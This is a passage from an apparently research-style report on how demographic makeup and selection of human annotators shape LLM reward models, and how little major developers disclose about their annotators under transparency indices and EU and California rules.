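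This near-null result is consistent with the group differences found elsewhere, because groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict their choices. If 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer A, someone who knows each person's group can guess 55% of choices correctly, compared with 50% otherwise. The same ten-point difference could still decide which answer a pooled reward model scores higher when opinion is evenly balanced. The study also left out politics and religion, which may predict views on contested subjects better than age or education do.

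### Modelling groups or people separately

If a developer records who made each choice, it can fit a reward for each group instead of one for everybody. In the two-group example, the reward gap between A and B would be −0.85 for group X and +2.20 for group Y, and the conflict would be visible. The developer then has several options:

- It can give each group the answer it prefers. With 80% X and 20% Y, this matches 74% of choices, compared with 58% if everyone gets B.
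- It can average the groups' rewards, weighted by size. This favours A as soon as Y makes up 28% of the pool, whereas ordinary pooling requires more than a third.
- It can protect whichever group would lose most. That favours A regardless of the groups' sizes, because Y's gap is the larger one.

The last two methods treat the size of a reward gap as the strength of a preference, which is risky because a gap of 2.20 may mean that Y's members care deeply about the choice, or only that nine in ten of them lean slightly the same way. A developer can therefore use separate reward models to find the conflict, but must still decide how to settle it.

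Giving each group its own answer still fails 26% of the time in this example, because 30% of X and 10% of Y disagree with their own group. Modelling individuals would avoid that, and Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest it predicts known people much better. But it needs a record of each person's choices, so it cannot help with new users. Meta designed its Community Alignment dataset partly for this kind of modelling, and its median annotator made more than three times as many comparisons as PRISM's. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see disagreement on a single question. But ten people are too few to measure that disagreement precisely, because the standard error on an even split is about 16 percentage points.

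Annotators in a diverse pool may also be unable to express their preferences because the answers on offer are too similar. Meta's researchers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious annotator can only choose the least unsuitable of them.

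When the researchers had 21 models answer the survey's prompts in English, almost all the answers leaned secular and individualist, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%.

They then used preferences from an AI judge to test whether training could move a model toward a chosen set of values, such as traditional ones. Models trained on ordinary answers were barely distinguishable from the originals. When the answers were deliberately varied, the judge found that the trained models expressed the chosen values better in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. A developer could therefore pay for a representative pool of annotators and learn almost nothing from its diversity if they compare only ordinary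 answers. Because the preferences came from an AI judge, the experiment does not show how a model would change if trained on the preferences of real groups of annotators.

### Other influences on a model's values

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that existing reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a particular group's point of view did not fix this. A reward model is built from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so these problems may not come only from the annotators.

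Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, separated the effect of the preference data from that of the starting model by training reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data. They scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for the first third and then stayed roughly constant.

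In these experiments, Llama and Gemma became similar only after training on about 100,000 comparisons or more. PLLuM used fewer, with 57,000 preference pairs, while Llama 2 used far more, with 1.4 million. The threshold is only a rough guide, because Christian and colleagues trained small models and tested two kinds of values. A third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen, remained different from the others even after 100,000 comparisons. But preference data did make the models more alike, so the starting model weakens the annotators' influence but doesn't eliminate it.

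A model's positions can also change between pretraining and preference training, when it is trained on example answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions of Llama and Qwen models on subjects such as immigration and abortion during training. Those positions changed quickly at this stage. After one Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The same model became more supportive of immigration after training on a different set of examples.

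Training on a standard preference dataset then changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no position moved by more than 13 points, but less so for climate change, where one training method moved support by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the preferred and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values. When they built a dataset of answer pairs with clearly different values, preference training could change the model's position. This agrees with Meta's finding about similar answers, and it suggests that a developer worried about its annotators' backgrounds should look at the people who write example answers as well as those who compare answers.

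Guidelines probably also reduce the effect of background, though the evidence is indirect. PRISM and Community Alignment asked people for their own opinions, so they show how much groups can differ when nobody tells them what to prefer. Commercial annotators usually work under detailed rules and may lose the job if they ignore them. Coyne points out that a task's wording indicates whose view annotators should give. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" tells them to set their own opinions aside, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an answer invites them to use those opinions. A direct test, which is still missing, would have the same groups judge the same answers with and without a developer's guidelines and measure how much the guidelines narrow the gap between groups. DICES suggests that even fairly specific questions leave plenty of room for disagreement.

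A company's policies can also outweigh annotators' preferences. In the documents Chalkidis surveyed, all the developers aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They often did not make clear who had chosen these aims, and they rarely explained which should take priority when they conflicted. If a developer decides that its model must stay neutral on abortion, it can write that into the guidelines, the example answers and the rules for discarding data. A change in the annotators' politics would then have little effect.

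### Asking the public for rules

Because written rules have so much influence, some projects have asked a cross-section of the public to help write them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, recruited 1,002 American adults to draft a constitution, the list of principles used in constitutional AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company did not track. The organisers also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

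Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and after removing duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals the organisers had 275. An algorithm divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement then received a score:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 95% of the larger group (708 members) and 50% of the smaller group (386 members) supported a statement, about 79% of all participants would be in favour, but the statement would score only 0.48 and be left out.

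*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a large group could not outvote a smaller one, but it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If 14% of people in each group opposed a principle and everyone else agreed with it, the score would be 0.74 and the principle would pass, even if the opponents all belonged to the same religious minority. The method also leaves out principles on which the two groups disagree, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the questions where people's backgrounds matter most.

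Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own standard one. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the question positively and less likely to refuse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge having no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any specific principle. It is therefore uncertain how much of the difference came from what the public asked for.

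The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic used the standard constitution for Claude at the time. The exercise had a small effect on Claude 3, as it was the source of an added principle on respect for disability rights, according to Anthropic's 2024 model card.

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project also used participants' input to revise a written document, the Model Spec. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, so a revision can affect deployed models even if no participant's rankings are used to train a reward model. However, OpenAI chose which proposals to accept. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result.

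### Whether the pool should be representative

A representative pool makes most sense for questions without a correct answer, such as how a model should discuss religion or when a joke becomes insulting. If people disagree and the company has no better claim to decide than its users, it should at least find out what those users think. The two-group example shows that a skewed pool can teach a model the opposite of what most people prefer, and the PRISM experiment suggests that narrow groups make worse choices for people outside them. Representation also gives people a reason to accept a decision they dislike. As with the authority role, this works only if the company agrees to respect the result.

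The case for using a representative sample of annotators is weak for factual questions, where expertise matters more than representation. Representative samples are also expensive, and they don't help if the candidate answers are all alike.

It is also unclear whom the pool should represent. A chatbot used worldwide has users in many countries, and a sample that mirrors the United States would poorly represent users in Brazil. Matching a population on age, gender and ethnicity does not guarantee that the sample matches its opinions, because people within each group disagree considerably. A random sample of the whole population would avoid this problem, but people who join survey panels and annotation platforms are volunteers, so samples drawn from them are not random samples of the population.

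Proportional representation does not protect minorities. Suppose group X makes up 80% of the population and chooses answer B over answer A 70% of the time, while group Y makes up the other 20% and chooses A 90% of the time. A representative pool would favour B, which receives 58% of all choices, despite group Y's strong preference for A. DICES and part of Community Alignment instead balanced their samples across certain groups, which gives small groups more weight than their share of the population would. A pool split evenly between X and Y would favour A, even though most of the population's choices go to B. The developer has to decide which outcome is fairer, and it can make that decision openly only if it records who its annotators are.

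## How much developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta explain much less about how they choose annotators than they once did. In 2022, OpenAI published its screening criteria, cutoffs and guidelines, along with a survey of the annotators it had hired. In July 2026, it described the data that it and its vendors had created for GPT-5.2 in two sentences. The EU and California laws on training data do not require developers to disclose who their annotators are. The most direct evidence suggests that the companies withhold this information because of competition.

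### An audit of six model families

The most systematic check of developers' documents is the audit by Chalkidis, last updated in September 2025. It covers OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis searched the papers, technical reports and system cards for answers to ten questions, such as who chose the model's objectives and how much preference data the company collected. The fifth question was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Chalkidis graded each model on each question, from 0 for no information to 4 for complete information that meets open-science standards.

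Chalkidis found detailed accounts of hiring and selection only in early papers, those on InstructGPT and Anthropic's project, both from 2022, and on Llama 2, from 2023. OpenAI and Meta disclosed nothing more about it for later models. For Claude 3 and again for Claude 4, Anthropic stated in general terms that it used "data work platforms". For Gemini, Google made broad statements about diversity and good practice.

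For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found no information on hiring or selection. Gemma's developers repeatedly say that they follow the methods used for Gemini, so Google may have seen no need to describe them twice. For Qwen 2.5, Alibaba published six criteria for annotators, including truthfulness, conciseness and the avoidance of bias, with a short paragraph on each, but it did not explain who applied them.

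The audit is reliable on its main finding but less so on details of the early projects. One person did all the grading, so there is no agreement rate between graders. Chalkidis also mistakes annotators' ethnicity for their location and misreports who ranked the answers for OpenAI. OpenAI's contractors ranked them, and customers only supplied the prompts. Chalkidis instead states that OpenAI collected preferences from customers on about 41,000 prompts, and wonders how customers could have judged answers without guidelines or training.

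Chalkidis also describes the early workforces as 30 to 40 people, the vast majority under 35. That description fits InstructGPT's workforce, but Anthropic's was older and, counting its red-team crowd, much larger. These mistakes don't affect the comparison over time, because the early papers are far more detailed than anything the same companies published later.

### The transparency index

A second check asks companies directly. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven of the companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Three indicators concern the people who write or judge training data:

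- The company names its five largest sources of new human-made data, such as an internal team or a particular vendor.
- It publishes the instructions it gave to each of those sources.
- It states what the workers earn, which countries at least a quarter of them live in, and what protections they have.

None of the three points requires a company to disclose how it tests candidates, how many annotators it uses, or how old or educated they are. A company could therefore earn all three without explaining how it selected its annotators.

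OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the three points. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows that OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to all three in its own submission for o3. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, quotes a fuller answer, in which Anthropic says it gets human-made data from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors" and considers further details proprietary.

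A developer can score zero on a topic even if it has disclosed some information about it. Anthropic has published wellbeing standards for its vendors, but it got no point for labour practices because it gave no information on pay. It also got no point for its instructions, although it had published some in 2022, because outsiders could not tell whether it still used them.

A company can earn a point while disclosing very little. It earns the point for labour practices, for example, if it states that it does not know what they are. If a contract forbids it to disclose something, it generally gets the point for saying so clearly. In the 2024 edition, several companies improved their scores partly by explaining that they used no human labour to create training data. The index is therefore better at measuring whether a company answers the question than how much it discloses about its annotators.

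The three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. IBM earned all 12 points, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer seven. The other ten companies averaged fewer than two, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none. IBM must therefore have earned all three points on human-made data and AI21 Labs at least two, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none of the three, like OpenAI and Anthropic.

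The scores are fairly reliable. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.75 if companies initially earned around 31% of the points. That is much higher than annotators usually reach on preference data, as expected for questions with a written standard and a yes-or-no answer.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some stricter. They had also merged the indicators on data labour into the broader group on data acquisition, so the totals do not show a trend in what companies disclose about annotators. Falling participation is simpler evidence of growing reluctance to disclose. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency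 Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped participating.

### What developers stated in 2025 and 2026

The latest first-hand statements include two summaries of training data published under EU law, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The table compares them with documents from 2025. None of the six gives the number of annotators or their screening tests, guidelines or demographics, so the table covers only what the companies wrote about vendors, workers and pay.

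| Document | Date | Vendors and workers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 system card | April 2025 | "human trainers" | Nothing |
| Meta, Llama 4 model card | April 2025 | "our vendors", unnamed | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 report | May 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 system card | May 2025 | "data work platforms", unnamed | A commitment to "fair and ethical compensation", without figures |
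| Google, summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family | July 2026 | Some data "directly from its workforce" | Nothing |
| OpenAI, summary for GPT-5.2 | July 2026 | "our vendors" and "experienced professionals", unnamed | Nothing |

Anthropic's statement is the most informative because it lists "preference selection" among the tasks Anthropic gives to outside workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The company's standard contract also requires vendors that supply crowdworkers to meet minimum expectations for the workers' wellbeing and to consider a set of best practices. Outsiders can learn from this what Anthropic requires of vendors, but not whether the vendors comply or how they choose workers.

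In its two sentences, OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, such as professional knowledge work. This agrees with press reports that developers now hire professionals. But "create data" could mean comparing answers, writing example answers or writing rubrics, so the statement does not establish that these professionals supplied preference data.

Google lists "human-preference data" among the material used to train the Gemini 3 Pro family after its initial training, and its summary for Gemma 4 contains the same phrase. Google does not say whether employees, contractors or users provided the preferences. It separately mentions data from "its workforce", which might include contractors or only employees. A single document covers models from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers could not tell if Google changed its annotators between them.

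The public record names some vendors for these recent models, but none of the names come from the developers' own documents. Mercor's customers, for example, became known through a security breach and the company's statements to potential investors.

Other developers disclose even less. Chalkidis left Mistral out of the audit because Mistral barely documents how it trains models on preferences. For one model, the company stated only that it had used a "paired feedback dataset". DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned two of the index's 12 points on data acquisition.

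### Projects that publish more

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta let people download their models, but a company that releases a model evidently doesn't have to explain who judged the model's answers. PLLuM, the publicly funded Polish project, published much more about its recruitment and tests than those companies did.

The PLLuM consortium had different reasons to disclose. According to Kocoń and colleagues, it wanted to give developers in other countries a process they could copy, and it presented the secrecy of commercial models as one reason Poland needed its own. It released 18 models and was not competing to sell them. Its example shows that describing recruitment and testing is practical, though doing so might still put a commercial developer at a disadvantage.

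Developers can publish the process, the preference data or both, and each allows different checks. OpenAI published InstructGPT's guidelines but not its comparisons, so outsiders cannot check how well annotators followed the rules. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons in 2022, and Chalkidis found no other preference data released for any of the six model families. Anyone can use these comparisons to test, for example, whether the workers favoured long answers. But outsiders cannot test how much the most prolific workers influenced that result, because the dataset does not identify them.

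OpenAI has released both kinds of information for its early research on summaries, including about 179,000 comparisons. It also released about 17,000 comparisons from a project on long answers to questions. More recently, Meta's researchers published the Community Alignment dataset with a record of who made each choice. These annotators may not be the ones who worked on Llama, and Chalkidis notes the same uncertainty about public datasets from Stanford and Nvidia. Such datasets are useful for studying how preferences vary, but they are weak evidence of how a company selects annotators for its commercial models.

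### What the rules require

The main rules concern the content of training data or the treatment of workers, and none requires developers to tell the public how they selected their annotators.

| Rule | Binding? | Who sees the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Yes | The public | Sources of data, with no specific question about annotators |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Regulators, on request | How the developer obtained and selected its data |
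| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | Yes | The public | Types of labels, but not who applied them |
| Partnership on AI guidance | No | No publication duty | Pay, instructions and treatment of workers |

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says they must follow an official template, which it calls a "common minimal baseline".

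The template has sections for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, AI-generated data and "other sources", but none for human judgments. OpenAI put its two sentences about vendors under "other sources", which asks only for a narrative description. A company can complete the template without saying how it chose or paid its annotators.

This follows from the purpose of the summary, which, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights, while taking account of developers' trade secrets. A novelist, for example, may want to know whether a company trained on a pirated library, and the age or education of the people who compared answers has no bearing on that.

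Developers were slow to publish even the training-data summaries that EU law requires. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal datos.gob.es (2025). In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that there were no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU and three days before enforcement began.

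The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, looked for summaries once enforcement had started. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its main complaints were that companies did not list the websites they had crawled, used vague language and made the documents hard to find. A developer could fix all three problems and earn a much better grade without adding anything about annotators.

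Regulators may be able to learn more than the public. The AI Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation, including how they obtained and selected their data, and to provide it to the authorities on request. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, includes a form for this documentation. Developers who complete it describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data, and their answers could cover vendors and perhaps the size of the workforce. But the form has no specific questions about screening tests or demographics, and developers do not have to publish their answers.

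Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the types of any labels they contain. For preference data, a developer could presumably comply by stating that each label records which of two answers someone preferred. The commentary *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises Anthropic's response to the law and argues that companies should respect its spirit, which was to give the public a deeper understanding of training data. That standard is fair for datasets in general, but the law gives critics little basis for demanding details about annotators because it doesn't require developers to describe the people who assign the labels.

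The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, has published guidance for companies that buy annotation work. It recommends paying at least a local living wage, running a pilot, choosing suitable workers, testing the instructions and giving workers a way to communicate with the company. None of these recommendations requires a company to publish anything. Google has said that its data collection for Gemini meets internal best practices based on this guidance, but it gave no pay rates, tests or instructions, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

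### Why developers say so little

Competition is the explanation for limited disclosure with the best direct evidence. Anthropic said publicly that it was withholding further details about its human-made data "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Lambert's description of leading developers' attitude to preference data supports this explanation. OpenAI gave no reason in its submission, so the evidence does not establish that every developer shares Anthropic's motive.

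Anthropic's explanation doesn't distinguish between kinds of information, but the argument from competition is stronger for some facts than for others. If a developer announced that it had hired 500 organic chemists, its rivals would learn where its model was weak. They could also learn from detailed guidelines how it handles difficult requests, and use a vendor's name to find the same annotators. They would learn very little from the share of annotators under 35. Pay is in between, because rivals could use it to make better offers, but vendors already advertise many of their rates.

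IBM's full marks also show that a commercial developer can choose to disclose this information, but IBM faces different incentives from a company whose main product is a popular chatbot. IBM mainly sells to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. The four companies in the index that mainly sell to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, computing and other resources as the remaining companies.

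There is less evidence that confidentiality agreements explain the developers' own silence. They do explain why workers and vendors rarely provide the missing information, but they mainly protect the developer, which could choose to name its vendors or publish its own guidelines. Anthropic would generally have received a point on the index for stating that a contract prevented disclosure, but it cited its competitive interests instead. Some vendor contracts may well restrict the developer too, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't give this as a reason in their statements.

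Chalkidis considers secrecy possible but puts more weight on other causes, including the growing use of AI feedback. There is good evidence for this shift. Meta, for example, reported that most of the data it used to train Llama 3 after the initial stage was model-generated. If annotators now supply a smaller share of the data, a developer may give them less space in its reports. But Anthropic refers to preference selection, Google to human-preference data and OpenAI to work by professionals, so people were still involved in training recent models. AI feedback can help explain why descriptions are shorter, but it doesn't explain why companies leave out how they select the people they still use.

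Another of Chalkidis's explanations is that developers have turned their attention to reasoning, images and agents, and now use their reports mainly for benchmark results and safety tests. The contents of the reports fit this explanation. However, a lack of attention cannot explain OpenAI's answers to the index. The researchers asked specifically about human-made data and gave the company at least four weeks to reply, but OpenAI chose not to provide an answer that would have taken only a few lines.

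Chalkidis also suggests that there may be nothing fundamentally new to report. That is plausible for the basic procedure, since people still compare answers and a model still learns from their choices, but much less plausible for recruitment, which has shifted from general freelance and crowd platforms toward professionals hired through vendors. Developers would have had much to report about this shift if they had kept their old standard of disclosure.

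Developers may also disclose less because they fear criticism. The decline in detail followed press reports from 2023 onward about outsourced annotation work, much of it in poorer countries, and contractors have since sued Mercor. If a company publishes figures that show low pay or a narrow workforce, critics can use them against it. But competition and the use of AI feedback also increased in those years, so the timing fits those explanations too. No developer has cited fear of criticism as a reason, so this explanation remains an inference.
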